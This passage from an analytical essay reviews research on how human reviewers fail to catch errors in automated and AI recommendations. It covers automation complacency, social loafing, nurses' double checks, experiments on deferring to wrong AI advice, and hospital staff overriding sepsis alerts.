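An employee who doubts a fake payment request but doesn't dare to ask about it may still make the payment, just as one who believes it would. Suppose two companies each run a drill in which 30 out of 100 employees act on a fake message from their boss. At the first company, all 30 believed the message, while at the second, 10 believed it and 20 had doubts that they kept to themselves. Both drills have a failure rate of 30%, but training people to recognise fakes would do little for the 20 who already had doubts.

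Most of the evidence so far fits deception better than fear. The university employees mainly cited an internal address and a relevant topic, and the Arup employee reportedly stopped doubting after the video call. But these drills were not designed to detect fear, and they detect it poorly because a click doesn't show whether the employee had doubts and overcame them.

Employers could ask people about their doubts right after a drill, anonymously and before revealing that the email was fake. Employees who already know it was fake may claim they suspected it all along, or hide a suspicion that would make their click look careless.

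An experiment would provide stronger evidence. An employer could remind all staff that fraudsters sometimes pose as managers, then give a randomly chosen group a way to verify requests with the security team without contacting the manager. If that group fell for fewer fake requests than staff who got only the reminder, the likely reason would be that checking had become easier or less awkward. To find out which, the employer could give another random group an equally quick way to reach the manager. If people used the security team's service much more than the direct line to the manager, reluctance to question the boss would be a plausible explanation.

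Even then, the result might understate how hard it is to challenge an AI system's output. A manager will probably be glad if an employee calls to check a fraudulent email sent in the manager's name, because the manager did not write it. But a reviewer who questions an AI recommendation that a manager has approved is also questioning the manager's judgment.

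## Double checks and the monitoring of automated systems

Reviewers also miss errors when they are under no social pressure. They may have stopped checking closely because the system is usually right or because a colleague will check too. Anyone who attributes missed errors to social pressure therefore needs to know how many errors reviewers miss without it.

### Why people stop watching a system that works

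Researchers used to study automation complacency (too little monitoring) separately from automation bias (too much trust in the advice). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought the two together and argued that both depend heavily on attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

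People tend to neglect checking automated work when they have other tasks to do. Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to check a risk score and also has to answer the phone. If the software gets one score in 10 wrong, the caseworker finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If it gets one in 500 wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours, and on almost any given day, answering the phone is a better use of two minutes. The caseworker may get into the habit of skipping the check without deciding to.

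Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They also thought that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes this "low-prevalence effect" in mammography, where there are three to five cancers in every 1,000 screenings. When an AI system improves from one error in 10 to one in 500, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

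### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Social loafing means putting in less effort because others share the task. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people also loaf when their teammate is a robot.

Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The program blurred each picture except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long it took. One group worked alone. The other group received boards that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. (The arm moved from board to board as if taking photographs, but it inspected nothing.)

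In the first three blocks of 80 pictures, red marks surrounded every defect. In the last block, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2. The first group therefore missed about twice as many (1.7 versus 0.8), although no student had a boss to offend and the experimenter could not see them work.

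The robot's partners did not uncover significantly less of each board or hurry significantly more, though Cymek and colleagues had expected them to do one or the other. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the picture area, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. They also rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly. The researchers therefore inferred that the robot's partners had moved the square over the defects without paying full attention to what it revealed. They did not measure attention, and suggest that future studies do so by recording brain activity.

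Other explanations are possible. Students who worked alone had searched for 72 defects unaided over three blocks, whereas those paired with the robot had seen those defects already marked and so had less practice at spotting them. The red marks may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the picture. The result is also statistically fragile. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which is defensible when researchers predict the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

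An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis had the opposite pattern. People who packed cotton balls into gift bags with a robot tended to report less effort than people who worked alone or with another person, but they packed just as many bags. It is also unclear whether "loafing" describes the circuit-board result, since a partner that makes no mistakes for three-quarters of the session should also produce ordinary complacency.

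If the inference about attention is right, employers can use logs of review time to detect rushed checks but not inattentive ones. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants who missed the hidden defect spent about half as long on the task as those who recognised it, whereas here the two groups spent the same time.

### Two people on the same task

In theory, a second inspector should help a great deal. Cymek gives the example of a person who finds 70% of faulty parts. If a second person is equally good and works entirely independently, the pair misses only the parts that both of them miss:

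1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

The pair finds 91%, and a third person would raise the total to 97.3%. This calculation assumes that each person's misses are independent of the others' and that nobody checks less carefully when they know a colleague is also checking.

People sometimes check less when someone else is checking too. In simulations of a chemical plant, participants had to verify an automated system's decisions, either alone or at the same time as a partner, and those with a partner verified fewer. In one of these experiments, two partners together did not cover significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

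Taking turns worked better, especially when the first person's verdict stayed hidden. Cymek and Manzey had participants check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. People who checked second and could see the ratings of a very reliable partner verified far less than people working alone, and they did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. When they could not see the ratings, neither partner reduced their effort. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both versions, including the one in which the second person checked less.

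A partner's actual performance seems to matter more than their reputation. In another experiment, researchers told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. The partner then found only 66% of the flaws in pictures of a copper component, and these inspectors detected as many flaws as those told nothing about their partner. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. These results offer some support for showing reviewers a system's mistakes before they start work. They also suggest that a manager's praise for a system may do less to make reviewers inattentive than a long run of correct outputs.

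Cymek's own two experiments used pictures that resembled mammograms, with about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs in each experiment. When the first inspector's marks were hidden, there was no sign of loafing, and pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The marks showed them where to look, which may explain some of the time they saved. Pairs again found more targets than individuals.

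Two checkers can make the same error even when the second hasn't seen the first's verdict. ISMP Canada, an organisation that works on medication safety, distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors that come from the task itself, such as a badly displayed decimal point. A colleague is unlikely to repeat the first kind by chance but quite likely to repeat the second. If an AI-written summary of a case file leaves out a letter, two caseworkers who read the summary separately will both miss the letter unless one of them opens the file.

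### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have made the most use of double checks, mostly without measuring their effect. Two nurses verify a medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012) cites a calculation that truly independent double checks would cut an error rate of 5% to 0.25%, a reduction of 95%. The few studies that had measured the effect by then found reductions of around 30%.

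For *Double checking medicines* (2008), Armitage reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. The reports included errors that had got past a double check, but the hospital's response did not seem to include looking into the check itself. (Such reports can't show how often double checks fail, because a check that works may never lead to a report.) Four problems emerged:

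- *Deference to authority.* The person checking trusted the other person's judgement over their own.
- *Reduced responsibility.* Each person relied on the other to catch mistakes.
- *Automatic processing.* One person might read out the items while the other nodded.
- *Lack of time.*

Only the first has much to do with rank, and even there fear may play a small part. According to Patient Safety Solutions, staff sometimes deferred to a colleague who was quick at arithmetic, regardless of job title. That sounds like informational influence, which can be reasonable but fails when the colleague makes a mistake.

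Johanna Westbrook's team later observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses of medicine (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, in which two nurses each go through the steps without hearing the other's answers. Only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information, for instance when one named the drug before the other had read the label.

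Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) reports that where double checks were compulsory, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The rates are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules, except wrong timing. When double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do one.

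A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something specific to look for. That could explain why voluntary checks did better, but nurses also chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways. The effect of compulsory checks is also hard to judge, because nurses skipped or failed to complete them for only 231 doses, leaving a small comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with compulsory checks reducing the odds of an error by about a third or increasing them by about a fifth. The study included so few independent checks that it provides almost no evidence on whether independence helps.

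It also recorded what the nurses did but not why. Some may have felt awkward about checking a colleague's work from scratch, but there are more ordinary explanations. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, the lack of a second nurse, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and a belief that the risk is low. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

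Nurses can also do a double-check and miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already occurred when a double-check was due, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together but did not recognise the mistake.

### When two nurses do work separately

Westbrook's team then ran a simulation trial in which 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the errors when in pairs, and attributes this to social loafing. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone.

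The formula for independent inspectors puts the gain in perspective. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and those misses are unrelated, the pair should catch

1 − 0.337 × 0.337 = 0.886

or about 89%. The pairs managed 78%, roughly half of the improvement that independence would have brought. Loafing could account for the shortfall, but so could the errors themselves. If some are hard for everyone, two diligent nurses will tend to miss the same ones.

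The benefit of working in pairs depended heavily on experience. Nurses with at least five years of clinical experience caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Less experienced nurses, who might seem to need a second checker most, caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that chance could explain. Nurses also said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned nurses to single or double checks of medicines for a simulated patient in an earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. According to Patient Safety Solutions, 33% of the double-check group and 9% of the single-check group caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. All of the double-check group caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group.

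In the double-check group, first nurses who found the order confusing always consulted the second nurse, while nurses in the single-check group often dismissed their own doubts. But the second nurse sometimes talked the first out of a correct suspicion, and tended to be older and more experienced when this happened. A partner gives a doubtful reviewer someone to ask, but a reviewer whose partner is confident and wrong would do better to trust the doubt. The first nurses may have been persuaded, since nothing in these accounts suggests that they were afraid.

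The case for compulsory double checks is unproven. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies that varied widely in quality, found too little evidence that double checking lowers error rates. Westbrook argues for dropping the requirement and letting nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile, and cites an American children's intensive care unit that did so for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children. That result is reassuring, but one unit's experience doesn't show what would happen in a hospital without barcode scanners or with less experienced staff. Patient Safety Solutions still favours independent double checks for a few dangerous medicines, but suspects that requiring them for most doses makes people treat them as a formality.

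The wording of a check may also matter. In a chemotherapy simulation, nurses caught more of certain errors with a checklist that named exactly what to compare than with one that told them to check the label against the order. A reminder to "think critically" had almost no effect. A checklist for an AI-written case summary might likewise include "Does the end date match the employer's letter?" rather than "Review carefully".

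### Two reviewers with the same boss

None of these experiments was designed to vary whether the two checkers feared the same person. Made-up rates can illustrate why this would matter. The reviewer in the earlier worked example notices 90% of errors and has a manager who heeds 80% of objections. That reviewer stops 72% of errors if always willing to speak up, and 36% if willing only half the time.

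Now add a second reviewer with the same rates. Suppose that each is willing half the time and that one person's willingness is unrelated to the other's. An error gets through only if both fail to stop it:

1 − 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.59

Together they stop 59%. Suppose instead that both answer to one manager, whose attitude makes them either both willing or both silent. Half of the time nobody objects and every error gets through. The rest of the time both are willing, and each fails to stop 28% of errors:

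0.5 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.28) = 0.46

The second reviewer now adds only 10 percentage points instead of 23. Adding even more reviewers makes the difference starker:

| Number of reviewers | Errors stopped, willingness unrelated | Errors stopped, same boss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 46% |
| 3 | 74% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

When reviewers share a boss, however many there are, they can't stop more than half of the errors, because half of the time they all keep quiet. A single reviewer who is always willing to speak up stops 72%.

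Even 46% may be too high, because the calculation treats the two objections as independent chances to persuade the same manager. If a manager who dismisses one reviewer would also dismiss the other, the pair stops about 40% of errors (0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8, where 0.99 is the chance that at least one reviewer notices the error). Loafing could remove the gain altogether. In the original version with a shared boss, the pair does no better than one attentive reviewer if each partner's rate of noticing errors falls from 90% to 59%.

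The calculation leaves out that a second reviewer could also make the first one braver. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when two colleagues refused to go on, and the confused nurses in the trial by Douglass and colleagues always turned to their partner. If having company raised the pair's shared willingness from 50% to 60%, they would stop 55% of errors, a bigger improvement than a third reviewer would bring. But someone has to voice the doubt first, and two people who have heard that overrides "attract questions" may each wait for the other to speak.

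A second reviewer who answers to the same manager as the first is mainly useful against individual lapses, such as a misread date or a moment's inattention, and adds much less when reviewers stay silent because of that manager. The same would apply to the two-person verification that EU law requires for some uses of AI. An employer could instead send the second copy of a file to someone in another office, without the first reviewer's verdict. The outsider might know less about the case and would need a way to object without going through the first reviewer's manager. But if the outsider were just as good at noticing errors and getting them corrected, the pair in the illustration would stop 59% of errors instead of 46%, in the same number of hours.

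## Experiments in which people check an AI's output

People sometimes go along with an AI's wrong answer on tasks they could do perfectly without help, even though correcting the AI can't hurt its feelings.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) showed that people sometimes follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong. Its four studies involved 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers classified simple images and sometimes saw a wrong recommendation that seemed to come from an AI. The studies adapted experiments like Asch's, replacing the group that gives the wrong answer with software.

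Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), an earlier version of the research with 1,085 workers, reports that workers followed wrong AI advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Because these figures are shares of tasks, they don't show how many workers followed wrong advice. A rate of 20% could mean that every worker followed it one time in five, or that a fifth of the workers always followed it and the rest never did. Moving a few people to other work could solve the problem only in the second case.

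Workers followed the AI's recommendations more often than identical ones from humans. Liel and Zalmanson (2020) had already found signs of this in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, which compared AI advice with advice that supposedly came from a crowd. If people complied mainly to avoid offending someone, the human advice should have had more influence, although online workers may not care much about offending strangers. A simpler explanation is informational influence, since workers may have assumed the software could detect something they had missed.

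Liel and Zalmanson argue that normative pressure, which they attribute to algorithms' legitimacy in society and at work, also contributes to overreliance. They measured this pressure as workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that the discomfort "partially mediated" the overreliance.

A crowd-worker also has a client, who pays for the work and presumably chose to show the AI's recommendation. Some of the discomfort may come from contradicting the client rather than the AI. If so, this pressure comes from another person, much as it does for a caseworker whose manager bought the software.

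Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high impact on real life. A higher impact raises V, the value of stopping an error, in the earlier inequality for when a reviewer objects, so the same discomfort is less likely to outweigh that value. Workers may also have looked more carefully. Higher stakes don't always help, though. Deutsch and Gerard's participants made more errors when their group could win a prize.

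### What partial mediation can prove

Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. Here, wrong advice would make workers uncomfortable about disagreeing, and that discomfort would make them follow the advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that workers misclassify 2% of images on their own and 20% when the AI gives wrong advice, a rise of 18 percentage points. The advice raises discomfort by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Among workers who saw the same advice, each extra point of discomfort goes with 3 more percentage points of errors. The part that runs through discomfort is then

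2 × 3 = 6

percentage points, or a third of the total. The other 12 points have some other cause, such as a belief that the AI knows better or a wish to finish quickly. That makes the mediation partial. The word "partial" doesn't indicate whether discomfort accounts for most of the effect or very little of it.

The calculation also assumes that discomfort causes people to go along with wrong advice. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the advice but not who feels uncomfortable about it, so something else might cause both the discomfort and the conformity.

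Self-doubt is one candidate. Suppose that 200 workers see the same wrong advice. Half of them trust their own eyes, and half don't:

| Workers | Uncomfortable about disagreeing | Follow the AI, whether uncomfortable or not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who trust their own eyes | 20 | 10% |
| 100 who doubt themselves | 80 | 40% |

Of the 100 uncomfortable workers, 34 follow the AI (2 confident and 32 doubtful), compared with 16 of the 100 comfortable workers. Uncomfortable workers therefore follow the AI about twice as often, although discomfort has no effect in this example. Researchers who ignored self-doubt would wrongly conclude that discomfort causes workers to follow the AI.

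Workers who go along with an answer because they doubt what they see are responding to informational influence, which the measure of discomfort should exclude. People may also interpret their feelings based on what they did, so someone who has just endorsed an absurd answer might say that disagreeing would have been awkward.

The mediation result therefore supports the normative pressure explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would vary the pressure itself, for instance by hiding disagreements from the client for a randomly chosen half of the workers. If those workers disagreed with the AI more often than the others, existing differences in self-doubt could not explain it.

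### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

In an experiment, Almog (2026), *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that being watched made people follow the AI less. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for a half-hour job categorising images. They answered each question, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's ratings would help decide which 30% of the freelancers to invite back at double the pay.

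For a randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. For the others, the specialist also saw how often workers had changed their answers to match the AI. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same job again with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when the switch was private and 26.2% of the time when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% in private to 76.4% when the specialist could see. They used less of the AI's advice but didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate.

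The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose whether the firm's public feedback on their profile would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who picked confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average.

The workers had some reason to worry about being judged for following the AI. Almog rehired some workers to rate others and based their pay only on how accurate their eventual partner was. On average, these raters marked a worker down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for getting one extra answer wrong. In another version of the experiment, Almog told workers that the HR specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but they still followed the AI less than workers whose switches were private.

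Two differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with Liel and Zalmanson's finding that workers felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI. Almog's workers had already given their own answer, so every switch was a visible change of mind. The images were also harder, so following the AI could more easily be seen as a sign of weak judgement.

People can feel pressure to accept an AI's output or to override it, depending on what they think the boss dislikes. Almog's workers thought that relying on the AI would look bad, while managers in some Polish job centres made it clear that overriding the software would look bad. An employer who publishes everyone's override rate to discourage rubber-stamping might therefore increase the number of overrides without improving their quality.

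The HR specialist in this experiment never sided with the AI, and Almog did not vary how much blame workers would get for a mistake. The results therefore can't show what happens when a manager has recommended the system, or when someone could lose their job over an override that goes wrong.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

If people go along with wrong output to spare a colleague's feelings, they should correct an AI more readily than a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece on how the source of an error affects whether people correct it. Each teacher saw one student's work and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A random half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI had.

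The work contained five answers, and a list beside it showed which were right. Teachers could work out the fair mark by doubling the number of right answers. It was 8 in the harsh version, which had four right answers, and 2 in the lenient version, which had only one. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

| Version | Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague's error | Average distance from fair mark, AI's error |
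|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 5 | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 5 | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off in either version. On average, teachers corrected a large part of the error, but they corrected harsh marks less when the marks seemed to come from an AI.

In the main analysis, which adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the AI label widened the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, in the harsh version. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the label clearly had some effect, but its size is uncertain. Without these adjustments, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

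In the lenient version, the label made no measurable difference, but teachers were further from the fair mark than in the harsh version, regardless of who had made the error. Perhaps many did not want to fail a student so badly. The estimate for the lenient version is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the AI label as large as the one in the harsh version. A combined analysis found a significant difference between the two versions, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

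### Deference without much trust

The experiment shows fairly directly that teachers deferred, because the students' work was the same under both labels and teachers had everything they needed to find the right mark. It is much less clear that they deferred because they trusted the AI, since trust is a belief and not a behavior.

After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities. In the harsh version, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These percentages overlap and add up to 120% because the researchers estimated each one separately, and teachers who think a grader is capable also tend to think it is responsible.

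The ratings are a bigger problem for the explanation that teachers left the AI's harsh mark in place because they thought it was more competent. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. An analysis can also produce a positive figure for ability if the AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader and teachers with a lower opinion corrected the mark less well, but that would be almost the opposite of trust.

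Teachers still saw the AI as less able when it was harsh, but the gap was smaller. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence", which could explain why the gap shrank. Goulas and colleagues describe their analysis of these perceptions as suggestive, partly because they asked about them after teachers had seen who had supposedly given the mark.

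The teachers weren't enthusiastic about AI grading in general either. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average belief that AI could grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. They may still have assumed that an AI's strict mark followed some rule, whereas a colleague's might just mean that the colleague was tired, but the experiment didn't test for this.

The results show no sign that teachers were sparing a colleague's feelings. That would have led them to correct the colleague less, but in the harsh version they corrected the colleague more. However, the colleague was imaginary, and the teachers were answering a survey of about seven minutes. They might have been more reluctant to change a mark given by someone they worked with.

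The AI label had a statistically significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or said they were good with technology, but not among teachers who were older, had only a first degree or were less confident with technology. This doesn't establish that the groups responded differently, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two hardly differ, and some of the confidence intervals overlap. Monash Business School presents the results as evidence that the keenest users are the most likely to defer, but a safer conclusion is that being good with technology offered no clear protection.

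### Doctors who decided before they saw the AI

Doctors resisted wrong AI advice much better in an experiment with patient mannequins, bedside monitors and paper charts. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with six patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

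For each patient, doctors first prescribed their own doses and then saw the AI's. They could revise their prescription, and had to say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented all the AI's recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, such as a sharp increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

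Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked a senior doctor for help instead. The researchers reasoned that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose. This is plausible in general, but it can't be assumed if the senior doctor is the one who wants the ward to follow the AI. In that case, only 83% might be stopped.

Junior doctors, those with less than five years of intensive-care experience, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and seniors in 28%. Juniors and seniors stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. But asking was easy in the experiment because the researchers offered every doctor the option with every patient, whereas a junior on a real night shift may have to wake a consultant and explain why.

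Committing to a dose before seeing the AI's probably protected the doctors, much as Deutsch and Gerard's participants made fewer errors after writing their answers down. The Greek teachers, by contrast, saw the wrong mark before giving their own. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the order matters.

Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for half of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the AI's screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors did not look more at the AI's explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. They may have rejected the advice mainly because it was so far from their own dose. If so, they would be worse at catching an unsafe dose that was close to what they had already prescribed.

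The success rate may also be lower on a real ward, because the unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme and made up a third of all the recommendations, and rarer errors are easier to miss. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may have made doctors look better at stopping them.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors kept stopping advice at the same rates, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one (99 × 0.29 = 28.7 safe and 0.83 unsafe per 100 recommendations). Some stops of safe recommendations could be reasonable, since doctors disagreed widely about the right doses. A manager who saw that record might well tell staff to override the system less often, which could also discourage them from stopping unsafe recommendations.

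### A nurse who argues for the AI

Festor and colleagues also tested whether another person could talk doctors out of their decision. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, a bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping it. The same member of the research team played the nurse throughout.

The decision stayed the same in 95% of cases. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but then accepted it.

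Two people are too few to give a reliable rate. A confidence interval suited to such small numbers, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 1.5% to 17%. The 95% may also include some doctors who accepted the unsafe advice from the start and so had no correct objection to abandon.

The two doctors who changed their minds after hearing from the nurse were both junior, but this is weak evidence that juniors are easier to sway. About half of the doctors were junior, so if rank made no difference, two doctors picked at random would both be junior about a quarter of the time. The experiment also had no group of doctors who answered the question twice without hearing from the nurse, so one or both of the juniors might have changed their minds anyway.

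The bigger limitation for studying hierarchy is that the nurse did not outrank the doctors. A doctor can decline a nurse's suggestion without worrying about a reference or a promotion. Some of the interviews on speaking up showed that an experienced nurse can still have a lot of influence over a junior doctor, but these doctors had not worked with this nurse before and probably would not again.

The nurse's script also contained arguments about the technology's benefits and limits, and about the law. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on these points could have protected the doctors. The two juniors may have agreed because the arguments convinced them, not because they felt awkward about refusing. The researchers could have checked this by asking them again in private.

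### Professionals who side with their employer

Employers can influence decisions even when nobody present is defending the AI. A European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending is relevant here, although it did not vary what the employer wanted. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

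The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Participants without an AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

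Even when either AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

The evidence on employers comes from interviews and workshops held with 13 volunteers after the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

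An HR officer who thinks this way may approve a discriminatory shortlist without feeling fear or embarrassment. This would be closer to the "engaged followership" explanation of Milgram's results, in which people obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's goals. A safe way to object would do little for someone who doesn't think it is their place to do so. But 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and Gaudeul and colleagues did not test whether it caused the choices in the main experiment.

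### No experiment with a boss who backs the AI

None of these experiments had a superior defend a wrong AI output, and none varied a manager's endorsement of the AI or the blame a reviewer could expect for overriding it. The surgical experiment described earlier showed that a senior's manner can strongly affect whether juniors object, but it involved no AI. Festor and colleagues gave doctors wrong AI advice and had someone argue against stopping it, but that person had no power over them.

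The effects can't simply be added together. A consultant's support for the AI's answer might make little difference to a junior who already believes it, because that junior has no objection to suppress. It might matter much more to a junior who is fairly sure the dose is wrong but now has to contradict both the software and the consultant.

A direct test could keep the simulated ward and replace the nurse with a consultant. After the doctor decides to stop an unsafe recommendation, the consultant would either say nothing about it or say, "I'd go with the AI on this one." The experimenters would choose at random which doctors heard the endorsement.

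The main obstacle is recruiting enough doctors. If a consultant's support reduced the share of doctors who stop unsafe advice from 83% to 70%, a study with one decision from each doctor would need about 330 doctors, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Festor and colleagues had 38, and each session took about an hour.

Researchers should also vary how much the consultant knows about the patient. Some doctors would meet a consultant who had just examined the patient, and others would meet one who had not seen the patient but had persuaded the hospital to buy the AI. If doctors gave way only to the first consultant, they would probably be deferring to better information. Social pressure would be a more likely explanation if they gave way just as often to the second, who knows less about the patient than they do.

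## Field studies of staff who work under AI recommendations

A few years ago, in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse, who coordinates the shift, told Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, to follow the protocol and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were not working well, the extra fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted, but Hart refused.

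A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believed that this averted a complication that could have killed her, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

Hart could refuse to give the fluids but could not prescribe anything else, so the treatment changed only because a doctor was within earshot. If the doctor had been in another room, the charge nurse could have asked another nurse to give the fluids. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for after the alert, and to do so he had to argue with a colleague who could cite both the software and the protocol.

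The charge nurse pressured Hart in person, but staff can also face obstacles that don't depend on anyone's displeasure. An employer may set a target that penalizes them for departing from the AI's recommendation, or the rules may leave the decision to someone else. A more receptive charge nurse would have made things easier for Hart, but would be little help to a nurse whose hospital doesn't let nurses override the system.

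### Nurses who need a doctor's approval

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, followed a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong. She thought the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, reports that Beebe said she would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood for a test, although this could expose the patient to infection and increase his costs, and the test came back negative.

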